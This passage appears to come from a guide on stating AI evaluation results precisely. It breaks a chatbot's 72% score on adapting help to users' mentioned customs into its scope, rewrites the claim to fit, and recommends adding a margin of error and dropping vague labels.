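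- **Amount:** 144 of 200 conversations, or 72%.
- **Concept:** adapting help to a custom that the user has mentioned.
- **Instances:** conversations in English about meals, gifts and invitations, under the chatbot's default instructions.
- **Population:** requests from office workers in the six countries where the evaluator collected examples.

The claim then becomes "In 72% of 200 English conversations in November 2026, our chatbot, using its default instructions, adapted its help to a custom the user had mentioned. The conversations were about meals, gifts and invitations at work in six countries, and people who follow the customs judged the replies."

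This wording is longer and less impressive, but a hospital in Nairobi could see from it that the test didn't cover patients, Swahili or customs that users leave unmentioned. The developer should add the margin of error, which is about six percentage points either way if the 200 conversations are a random sample of such requests. It should drop "high" until it can compare 72% with something, such as the scores of other chatbots or of people who do this work. It should also drop "cultural intelligence", because the test covered only part of one of the four capabilities that the term includes.
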